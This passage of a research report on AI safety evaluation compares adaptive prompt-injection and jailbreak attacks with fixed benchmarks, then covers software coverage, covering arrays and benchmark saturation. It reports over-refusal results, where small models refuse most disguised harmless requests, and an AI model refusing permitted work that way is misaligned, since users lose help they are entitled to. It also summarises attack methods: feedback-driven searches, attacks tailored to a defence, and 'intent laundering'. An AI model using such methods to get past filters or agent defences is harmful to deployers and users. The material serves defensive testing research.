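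| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 16.8% | 15 attempts | Answers and outcomes |
| Derya and Sunar | JBShield on Llama 3 8B | 0% | 53.4% | 600 search steps | Weights and the detector |

### What caused the rises?

An adaptive attacker can do better because of greater skill, extra attempts, feedback from the target or knowledge of the defence. Most of the comparisons in the table change several of these at once. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, the fixed attack used a single template, while the evolutionary attack had up to 800 queries, feedback after each one and a capable language model to write the next. Their reinforcement learning attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. Those results show how much a well-equipped attacker can achieve, but not which advantage mattered most.

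Attackers succeed more often when they can make more queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum budget. The attacker also learned from its queries, so the drop reflects both more attempts and the feedback from them.

Repetition could explain part of the rise that Jain and colleagues found. Three of their 945 first attempts succeeded. If attackers made 15 independent attempts, each as likely to work as a first attempt, about 5% of them would succeed at least once, compared with the 11.4% who did. But three successes are too few for a precise estimate, and they are consistent with a figure anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

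Jain and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only half could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, and those without it succeeded in none. This is the best evidence in these studies that attackers gain from adapting, not only from making more attempts. However, the test covered only three scenarios, and some of the benefit may have come from attackers remembering what they had tried and avoiding repeats, rather than from learning how the defender responded.

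Much of what an attacker learns applies only to one target. When Jain and colleagues saved successful attack sequences and replayed them, 67% worked on the same model but only 12% worked on a different one. A static test set made from one model's failures would make other models look much safer than they are.

Nasr and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the defence MELON. The evolutionary attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% when it had the paper and the implementation. Even the lower rate was far above the 23% that the fixed template achieved.

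Tailoring attacks to the defence made a larger difference in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. They compared attacks that a search had optimised on an undefended agent with attacks designed for each defence. Against a filter that blocks garbled text, tailoring raised the success rate from 24% to 76% on one agent and from 22% to 61% on the other. Against a defence that paraphrases incoming text, it raised the rate from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%. The tailored searches also ran for at least twice as many steps as the standard search, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

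*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the success rates of three search methods against Gemini 2.0 with the Spotlighting defence, before and after each method was adapted to that defence. One method's success rate rose from 18% to 82% while its queries fell from 31,720 to 3,640. Another rose from 13% to 65% with half the queries, and the third rose from 75% to 82% with a quarter of the queries. Extra attempts can't explain these rises, although an adapted search may benefit from feedback on its attempts as well as from knowledge of the defence.

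In the feedback experiment by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 11 of 18 trials as an attacker with the history, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2 of 18. Both had the same number of attempts, feedback and targets, so the result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the attacker. A model may also do badly as an attacker because it refuses to write attacks, a limitation Jain and colleagues list.

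Human skill is harder to isolate. Contestants beat every challenge with limited information about the defences, but there were hundreds of them. The JBShield result is a clearer example of expertise, because JBShield's designers had already tried an adaptive attack. Derya and Sunar needed three successive attack designs, and succeeded by working out which part of the detector to attack.

### Do these results apply to real products?

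Many of the targets were academic defences that no large company relies on, but Nasr and colleagues also tested Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, both with commercial models behind them. In the recent test of Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer commercial model, the attacker still succeeded about a third of the time at the maximum budget.

A more serious objection is that Nasr and colleagues left out a promising kind of defence. Some systems make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. The researchers excluded these because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They point out that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DRIFT, which restricts an agent with rules and isolates suspected injections. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack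 success rate on each of three models, but the rate stayed below 10%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. So the failure of 12 defences doesn't show that every design will fail.

The studies also use different tasks, models and definitions of success, which makes their numbers hard to compare. The evolutionary attack by Nasr and colleagues beat MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, while the best attack by He and colleagues beat it 25% of the time. But Nasr and colleagues attacked a model with 70 billion parameters and had four times as many queries, while He and colleagues attacked one with 4 billion, on cases chosen for their vulnerability. These results don't show how much each difference mattered. The direction of the effect is more consistent across studies than its size. *PIArena* (2026), for instance, found that an attack guided by feedback did significantly better than static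 attacks against nearly all the defences it tested.

The budgets for attacks that need a model's weights were often unrealistic, at least for somebody attacking a closed commercial product. The evolutionary attack needed a much smaller budget. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, and a person could send that many by hand. Bans could still stop many of these attacks, but somebody planning a prompt injection can often practise on their own copy of the agent, where every failure looks like ordinary use or nobody is watching.

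The remaining objection is that real products combine several safeguards. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations. Nasr and colleagues did, and they say their attacks still worked. Their AgentDojo results include Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of it with extra training against prompt injection. Comparing the two models behind the same filter shows what the training adds to the filter.

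| Filter | Success on Llama 3.3 70B | Success on MetaSecAlign 70B | Median queries, Llama | Median queries, MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |

The second layer made almost no difference to how often the attack eventually succeeded, but it doubled or tripled the number of queries needed. The extra queries do little to hinder an attacker who can practise in private, but they help a lot if the company can detect failed attempts. If each failed query carries a 10% risk of a ban, raising the number of queries needed from 22 to 70 cuts the attacker's chance of avoiding a ban from about 11% to less than 0.1%.

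Layers may help more if one of them doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that kept revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was after secrets the testers had planted, and code can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognise every useful answer about weapons.

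A few other defences have held up so far. He et al. trained a model to check each action against the user's original request, and none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than three of 40 cases (7.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Derya and Sunar built a replacement for JBShield and kept their own best attack to 7%, with 13 times the computation. Both results come from the people who designed the defence, and work on image classifiers gives good reason to wait for independent tests.

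An adaptive attack can also fail because it gets no signal about which of its attempts are better. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence against prompt injection, describes such an attack. The paper leaves those runs out of its results, though they could have been reported as a success rate near zero, and claims robustness only to static attacks.

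## What does coverage prove in software testing, and does it carry over?

If adaptive attackers succeed by trying things a fixed test leaves out, one response is to include more in the test. Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades. They measure *coverage*, the share of some defined set of things that a collection of tests (a *test suite*) exercises. Coverage is appealing because a test can't find a bug in code it never runs, but engineers still disagree about how much a high figure proves.

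### Statements, branches and combinations

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach, counting two outcomes for each "if". Suppose a program sets *x* to 1, changes *x* to 0 if option A is on, and then divides 10 by *x* if option B is on. Two tests, one with only A on and one with only B on, run every statement and take every branch, and both pass. But the program divides by zero and crashes when both options are on.

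*Combinatorial coverage*, or *t-way coverage*, measures coverage of settings instead of code. It is the share of all possible combinations of settings for *t* factors at a time that appear in at least one test. With *k* factors and *v* settings for each, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ combinations to cover, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*. The two tests above include two of the four combinations of A and B, so their 2-way (or *pairwise*) coverage is 50%, and the crash occurs in the untested half.

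A full grid of harm categories and attack operators automatically has 100% pairwise coverage of those two factors, but the figure depends on what the designers count as a factor. In *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, if "image variant" and "text variant" are two factors, covering every pair requires testing every image variant with every text variant. If the designers split each variant into a family and a level, a smaller set of tests is enough. Coverage also depends on which list the designers use. MLCommons' 12 attacks reach all eight categories in its classification (100%) but at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms (71%).

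### Does higher coverage catch more bugs?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs. They used *mutation testing* to measure how well each suite finds bugs. In this method, a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, puts one small fault in each (such as a reversed condition) and counts the copies on which at least one test fails. They scored each suite on the share of all faults it caught and on the share it caught of the faults in code it had run. The table shows how closely each score followed statement coverage, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

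| Program | Correlation with share of all faults caught | Correlation with share caught in code the suite ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Larger suites run more code and catch more faults, so some of this correlation may come from size alone. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations fell, almost to zero for Joda Time. For Apache POI, the correlation between coverage and the share of all faults caught fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better, including one very similar to the standard that US aviation rules set for the most critical software. They concluded that low coverage may be a sign of an inadequate suite, but that high coverage does not show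 that a suite is effective.

The negative figure for HSQLDB, a database, comes from tests that ran a lot of code without catching many of the faults in it. A grid can have the same problem, because a weak role-play prompt fills the role-play column just as well as a strong one.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a later group that included Holmes, dispute the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argue that developers write tests to exercise more of the program, not to reach a set number, and that the suite grows as a result. If coverage helps partly by prompting developers to write more tests, holding suite size fixed removes some of the benefit the earlier study was meant to measure.

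Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in similar studies that score a suite only on whether it catches one particular bug. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests catch a real bug, so 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the tests catch it. With so many suites succeeding, the correlation between coverage and success can't exceed about 0.56, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. This problem doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored suites on thousands of faults at once.

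In their own experiment on 231 real bugs, Chen and colleagues built suites by picking existing tests at random and keeping only those that increased coverage. These suites were more likely to catch the bug than suites of the same size chosen purely at random. But even when they covered everything the developers' full set of tests covered, they were still substantially less likely to catch the bug than the full set. Coverage is therefore a sensible way to choose the next test, but reaching 100% doesn't mean that testing is finished. Similarly, a benchmark designer has good reason to add an operator unlike any on the list, but a complete list wouldn't show that a model is safe.

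More recent results are mixed. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release in 100 open-source Java projects. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between line coverage and the share of planted faults caught. However, almost all of those suites had close to 100% coverage, so there was little variation in coverage to correlate with fault detection.

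Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, they examined 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for Java programs. Coverage was informative for comparing models when the code started out correct and the tests had to catch bugs that later changes might introduce. It was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. Suite size mattered little in either case. Running the same grid before and after a model update resembles the first case, but searching a new model for unknown weaknesses is more like the second, so high coverage is less reassuring there.

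### When bugs are rarer than coverage

A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds very large numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. Fuzzers often find no bugs, so researchers compare them by how much code they reach, which is called coverage. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieved and the bugs it found. But when they ranked the fuzzers by coverage and again by bugs, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.49 after 23 hours. A fuzzer that reaches more code than another therefore doesn't necessarily find more bugs.

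*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Böhme worked on, partly supports using coverage to compare fuzzers. It split the benchmark programs into random halves and measured how well the ranking of fuzzers on one half predicted the ranking on the other. Rankings by bugs agreed only weakly between halves on Google's FuzzBench platform, and moderately on Magma, a benchmark designed around known bugs. This may be because bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change the order. On FuzzBench, the ranking by coverage on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better than the ranking by bugs did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well.

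There is a good argument for measuring something common, such as coverage, instead of something rare, such as bugs, and it could favour grids. Adaptive tests of language models often rest on a few dozen cases, so their rankings may be noisy, while a grid collects thousands of answers. But a fuzzer's coverage and bugs come from the same search, whereas a grid score and a successful adaptive attack come from different prompts, often written by different people, so there is less reason to expect grid scores to track the success of adaptive attacks.

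### How many factors does a failure need?

Testers can rarely run every combination of input values. Twenty inputs with ten values each, for example, have 10²⁰ combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that most failures depend on only a few inputs, or factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, collects evidence from six kinds of software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures that depended on no more than the stated number of factors.

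| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

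The collision-avoidance figures come from bugs that researchers planted, and the rest from naturally occurring bugs. No failure took more than six factors to trigger. Pairwise testing would have caught 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 62% of those in network security, and the guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule". If no failure needs more than *t* factors, then testing every *t*-way combination is in some sense as good as testing everything. But nobody can know *t* in advance for a new system, and the medical data covered only the 109 recalls, out of 342, whose records had enough detail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) adds two conditions. The software's behaviour must not depend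 on complex sequences of events, and each variable must have a small set of values. A chatbot meets neither condition, because an attacker can build up to a request over several messages and there is no small set of ways to word it.

### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes every *t*-way combination at least once. For three on/off switches, four tests cover every pair:

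| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Testing every combination of all the switches would take eight tests, so the saving is small here, but it grows quickly with more switches. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give an array that covers every 3-way combination of ten switches in 13 tests instead of 1,024. For *k* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every *t*-way combination grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *k*, so adding factors requires few extra tests, while covering larger combinations requires many.

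The same idea could shrink a safety grid. With ten harm categories, ten operators and ten languages, 100 of the 1,000 cells are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors. A tester could number the values of each factor from 0 to 9, then test harm category *i* and operator *j* in language (*i* + *j*) mod 10. But if a weakness appears only with one particular combination of category, operator and language, there is only a one in ten chance that the chosen cells include it.

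Even when a cell is on the list, testing it might not reveal its weakness. Covering arrays were made for software that fails every time the right conditions occur, so testing each combination once is enough. A language model that gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time in some cell will pass a single test there 80% of the time.

### Ten tests for 67 components

Suppose a tester has 67 attack components, the number in FAR.AI's collection, and can switch each one on or off. There are 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs, each with four on/off settings, which makes 8,844 combinations to cover. If the tester can combine the components freely, ten tests can cover them all.

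Mathematicians have an exact formula for this case, which *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. With *N* tests, the largest number of on/off components whose pairs a tester can cover is

*k* = C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉)

where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up. Nine tests can handle C(8, 5) = 56 components and ten can handle C(9, 5) = 126, so 67 components need exactly ten. Dwyer and Stevens (2022), in *Covering arrays*, the documentation for a mathematics program, give the same formula and a way to build the array. According to NIST, the smallest possible size is generally unknown outside this special case.

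The tester leaves every component off in the first test, then switches each component on in five of the other nine tests, with a different set of five for each component. The first test covers "both off" for every pair. Any two components have different sets of five, so each is on in some test where the other is off. Two sets of five chosen from nine tests must overlap, so both components are on in at least one test.

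This is elegant, but it would be a poor way to test a language model. Each of the 67 components appears in five of the nine tests, so a prompt contains about 37 components on average. A request that has been translated, encoded, misspelled, put into a story and changed in dozens of other ways is probably unreadable. Some components also can't go together, such as two instructions to answer in different languages.

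Components can also cancel each other out, which software testers call *masking*. Suppose one pair of components would work on its own, but each other component has a 5% chance of spoiling it. With 35 others switched on, the pair still works only 17% of the time (0.95³⁵). If the chance is 10%, that falls to 2.5%. The average pair appears together in only about three of the ten tests, so the model could easily refuse all ten prompts while remaining vulnerable to dozens of pairs. Even after a successful attack, the tester wouldn't know which of the 666 pairs among the 37 components was responsible, and would have to remove components one at a time to find out.

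A tester can avoid most of the masking by using fewer components in each prompt, at a price.

| Design | Prompts for each harmful request | Components in each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pairwise covering array | 10 | 0 in one prompt, about 37 in each of the others |
| Five components at a time, covering every pair | At least 222 | 5 |
| Every pair separately | 2,211 | 2 |
| Every triple separately | 47,905 | 3 |

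Even these figures ignore order, although translating a request and then encoding it gives a different prompt from encoding it and then translating it. Testing every pair in both orders would take 4,422 prompts. The designs with few components look much more useful than the ten-test array, because a person could at least interpret their results.

Research on neural networks has started to address this. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier work used covering arrays to produce varied test inputs for deep learning, but didn't model how combined changes affect a network's behaviour. *M³-Test* runs a complete library of combinations and then checks which failures a smaller suite would have found. Safety testers could run the same check on any full grid if they kept the individual results. If a tenth of the cells would have found nearly all the failures, a smaller design might be adequate for the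 next model; otherwise, the tests it saved would not justify the failures it missed.

### Coverage inside a neural network

A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, because nearly every input runs the same multiplications. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed an alternative called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons (its small internal units of calculation) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Their system, DeepXplore, searched for inputs that raised this share and made several networks give different outputs. It found thousands of errors in image classifiers and other systems.

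Disagreement between networks is a fairly direct sign of an error, so DeepXplore's success didn't show that neuron coverage was responsible for finding errors. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in 2020 by generating test inputs that deliberately increased neuron coverage. Higher coverage tended to go with fewer defects found, less natural inputs and a narrower range of predictions. *M³-Test* cites this kind of result as its reason for judging a test suite by the failures it exposes instead of by coverage alone.

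A branch in ordinary code usually does something a programmer can describe, such as handling an expired password, whereas a neuron may respond to many unrelated things. A network may also fail because of a pattern across thousands of neurons, even if earlier tests have activated each of them. A method called DeepCT addresses part of this problem by measuring combinations of active neurons, but there are far more combinations to cover than individual neurons.

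*RACC* (2026) applies the idea to language-model safety by measuring coverage of safety-related concepts, and combinations of them, in a model's internal representations. On the ORBench prompt set, adding jailbreaks raised one of its combination measures by 26.78% on average, while adding reworded or irrelevant prompts had little effect. A neuron-level measure rose by 43.26% on the same set, an increase that *RACC* calls misleading.

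A measure that ignores rewordings is clearly better than counting prompts, since a benchmark can grow very large without testing anything new. It could also help testers notice when two differently named operators affect a model in much the same way. But the history of neuron coverage suggests checking whether suites with higher coverage find more unsafe answers than other suites of the same size before using such a measure as a target. Coverage based on the concepts a model already has could also miss a jailbreak that works because the model fails to classify the request as dangerous.

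### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Fuzzing researchers have another way to decide when to stop. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out during the Second World War how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. If *n* observations include *f*₁ kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next one is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

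An ecologist who has caught 1,000 butterflies, including 20 species seen only once, has about a 2% chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. If every species has turned up many times, there are probably few left to find. In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed using this estimate for fuzzing, treating each path through a program as a species. If 12 paths have been seen only once after 10,000 inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 0.12%.

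This number would be very useful for jailbreaks, but a grid can't supply it. The designers choose the operators and use each one hundreds of times. No operator appears exactly once, so *f*₁ is zero and the formula puts the chance of seeing anything new at zero, however short the list. The estimate requires attempts sampled from a population, such as the attacks that a chatbot's users send in a month or the entries in an open contest.

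It also needs agreement about what counts as the same jailbreak. Suppose a contest produces 1,000 successful attacks. If any difference in wording counts as a new kind of attack, all 1,000 kinds appear once and the estimated chance that the next attack will be new is 100%. If the organisers sort the attacks into MLCommons' 17 mechanisms and each mechanism appears many times, the estimate is zero. A useful classification would fall between these extremes, ideally treating two attacks as the same if the same repair stopped both.

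The hardest requirement to meet is that the population stays the same. Many fuzzers save inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them, so their chance of finding any particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed in 2021 that the standard estimates are substantially too low for these fuzzers, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. They also developed corrections for this adaptation. People who attack chatbots adapt in less regular ways, and they read each other's work, so one new idea can change what thousands of people try the next day. Good and Turing's formula might reasonably estimate how often ordinary users will find something new next week, but it would be a bad estimate of what a determined attacker will find.

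### Bugs and attackers

Software bugs don't move towards the parts of a program that nobody has tested. Suppose a program has 100 equally common combinations of settings, testers have checked 90 of them, and one of the remaining ten is broken. An ordinary user has a 1% chance of hitting the fault on each use. An attacker who knows which combinations the testers checked can find the fault within ten tries by testing only the others. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% would help ordinary users a little, but if the fault were in the one combination left unchecked, the attacker would find it on the first try.

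Attack coverage also has no fixed total to measure against. A program has a definite number of statements, but any text might be a jailbreak, so covering 100% of attacks can only mean covering 100% of the attacks on a particular list. Removing untested attacks from that list would raise the coverage figure.

Still, a tester who measures coverage can learn a lot from the gaps. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as the part of the input space where nobody has shown that the software works. The same accounting would show whether a benchmark lacks prompts in Swahili, pairs of operators or conversations longer than one message. Knowing about these gaps is useful even if filling them proves little, and human attackers working without a list might leave the same gaps without noticing. Safety benchmarks would be easier to interpret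 if their designers published these omissions as prominently as the scores.

Whether pairwise or 3-way coverage is worth the money depends on how many components successful jailbreaks need, which researchers could measure. In software, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. One factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, two were enough for 99% and three for all of them. This is encouraging because attackers do look for such flaws, although simple flaws are also the ones people are most likely to find and report. A similar study of jailbreaks could take a large collection of successful attacks and remove one component at a time until each attack stopped working. If most attacks needed only one or two components, testing all 2,211 pairs of 67 components would be worthwhile. If many needed five, there would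 be about 9.7 million combinations to cover, and a search guided by the model's answers would make more sense.

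## Why do grid benchmarks lose information over time?

Even a grid with good coverage becomes less useful as scores on it improve. Once the best models all block nearly every attack, their scores no longer distinguish them, and the benchmark has reached *saturation*. The models may have become safer, but scores can also rise for reasons that don't protect against new attacks.

### Four reasons for a rising score

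In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and may well be right, but the two percentages alone are compatible with four explanations.

In the best case, the model has really improved at recognising harmful requests, however people disguise them, so its refusal rate should stay high on new prompts and on attack operators its developer has never seen.

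Another possibility is *contamination*, where the test material, or something very close to it, was in the training data. A tester can check by writing new prompts with the same operators and harm categories. If the refusal rate falls, the model had probably learned the old prompts. If it falls only when the operators are new too, the model had learned the operators. OpenAI made a similar check on ExploitBench, a capability test in which a model must turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, so the company built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

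The model may also have learned to recognize the surface form of an attack and refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing it on harmless requests written in the same form would show this.

Finally, the operators may be out of date. Some attacks work only because a model is easily confused, or because someone tuned the wording to one model. A stronger model may decode a request written in cipher and refuse it as it would refuse the plain version. The score then rises even if the model is no better at resisting the attacks people use now. To check, a tester can retune the same operators for the new model. If the retuned operators work, the old prompts were out of date but the weakness was still there.

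### Tests that wore out

Designers of general AI benchmarks ran into saturation well before safety testers did. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) estimates that models took about 15 years to approach human performance on the handwritten digits of MNIST and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year, although its designers had described solving it as beyond current methods.

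Nie and colleagues tried to build a test that would last longer by having people write new questions to fool current models. Each question gives a passage and a statement, and the model must label the statement as supported by the passage, contradicted by it, or neither. Paid writers saw the model's answer after each attempt and continued until they fooled it or ran out of tries. Other people then checked that the model's answer was wrong. The researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and repeated the process.

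| Round | Share of written examples with a confirmed model error | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, so its Wikipedia row is the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds. The models became harder to fool, as shown by the extra work a person had to do to fool them, and a fixed test can't measure that work.

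The same experiment shows that training on old questions may do little to help with new ones. When the researchers added first-round examples to the training data of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, its accuracy on other first-round questions rose from 54.0% to 68.7%, but its accuracy on third-round questions went from 22.4% to 22.0%. The comparison is harsh because writers had aimed the third round at close relatives of RoBERTa, but BERT, an older model, gained only half a percentage point on the same questions.

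Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public platform, *Dynabench*, with four tasks, including hate-speech detection. They argued that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical use. They also expected the work to become harder as models improved and to need expert linguists.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and their successors

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, left safety-trained models little room to improve from the start. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), AdvBench's creators found that these models already refused nearly 100% of the plain requests. They had built the set to test an automated attack, which succeeded more than 80% of the time on some models. Other researchers then reused the plain requests to test refusal.

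HarmBench has had a similar history. Its original version applies many attack methods to each request, but HELM Safety, Stanford's collection of five safety tests, sends the requests without any attack. The table shows the range of HELM scores for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 is a perfect score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the scores in November 2025 for *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

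| Test | Contents | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests about severe harms | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts from people's earlier attempts to elicit harm | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, with harmful lookalikes | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's database, which covers 81 models, marks the HELM version of *HarmBench* as saturated. It does the same for *SimpleSafetyTests*, *XSTest* and *Anthropic Red Team*. A saturated test can fail to separate the best models but still expose weaker ones. Scores on HarmBench range from 0.40 to 0.98, with Grok-4 at 0.40 and DeepSeek's R1 at 0.47.

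High scores on these older sets are weak evidence of how models handle differently worded requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models and found average attack success rates of 3.9% on AdvBench, 10.6% on HarmBench and 3.5% on StrongREJECT. After they removed overtly alarming language while trying to preserve the harmful purpose, the rates rose to 87.5%, 79.1% and 88.1%. An automated judge decided whether the answers were harmful and usable, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judge error would have to be very large to explain the difference. The models had apparently learned to react much more to the wording of requests than to their purpose.

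AdvBench also has fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of its requests were nearly identical to at least one other. A model that has learned to refuse one of them will probably refuse its near-copies too, and each refusal will count as a separate success.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

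*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high.

The index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate error. By default, they use the square root of the number of test items, so they treat a test with 100 items as if it had ten. Among the six models' SimpleSafetyTests scores, the best is 1.00 and the fifth-best is 0.97, which gives an index of about 0.73. Counting all 100 items would reduce the index to about 0.05. They report that the order of the 60 benchmarks changes little when all items are counted, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

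The share of saturated benchmarks rose with age, from 42.9% of those under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. This is partly a result of how the saturation index is calculated, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index, but a larger test can also detect smaller differences between models.

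Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against secrecy, however, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Refusing everything

On a test made up only of harmful requests, a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe", as Maple and colleagues put it. XSTest pairs harmless and harmful requests to detect *over-refusal*, which is the refusal of harmless requests. For example, asking how to kill a computer process sounds violent but is harmless.

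XSTest doesn't disguise its requests, though, so a model can do well on it and still refuse everything that resembles a jailbreak. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by applying the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests on similar topics. The disguise replaced letters with lookalike characters and added a template that told the model about the encoding. The table gives refusal rates for four small open-weight models, with 100 requests per condition.

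| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

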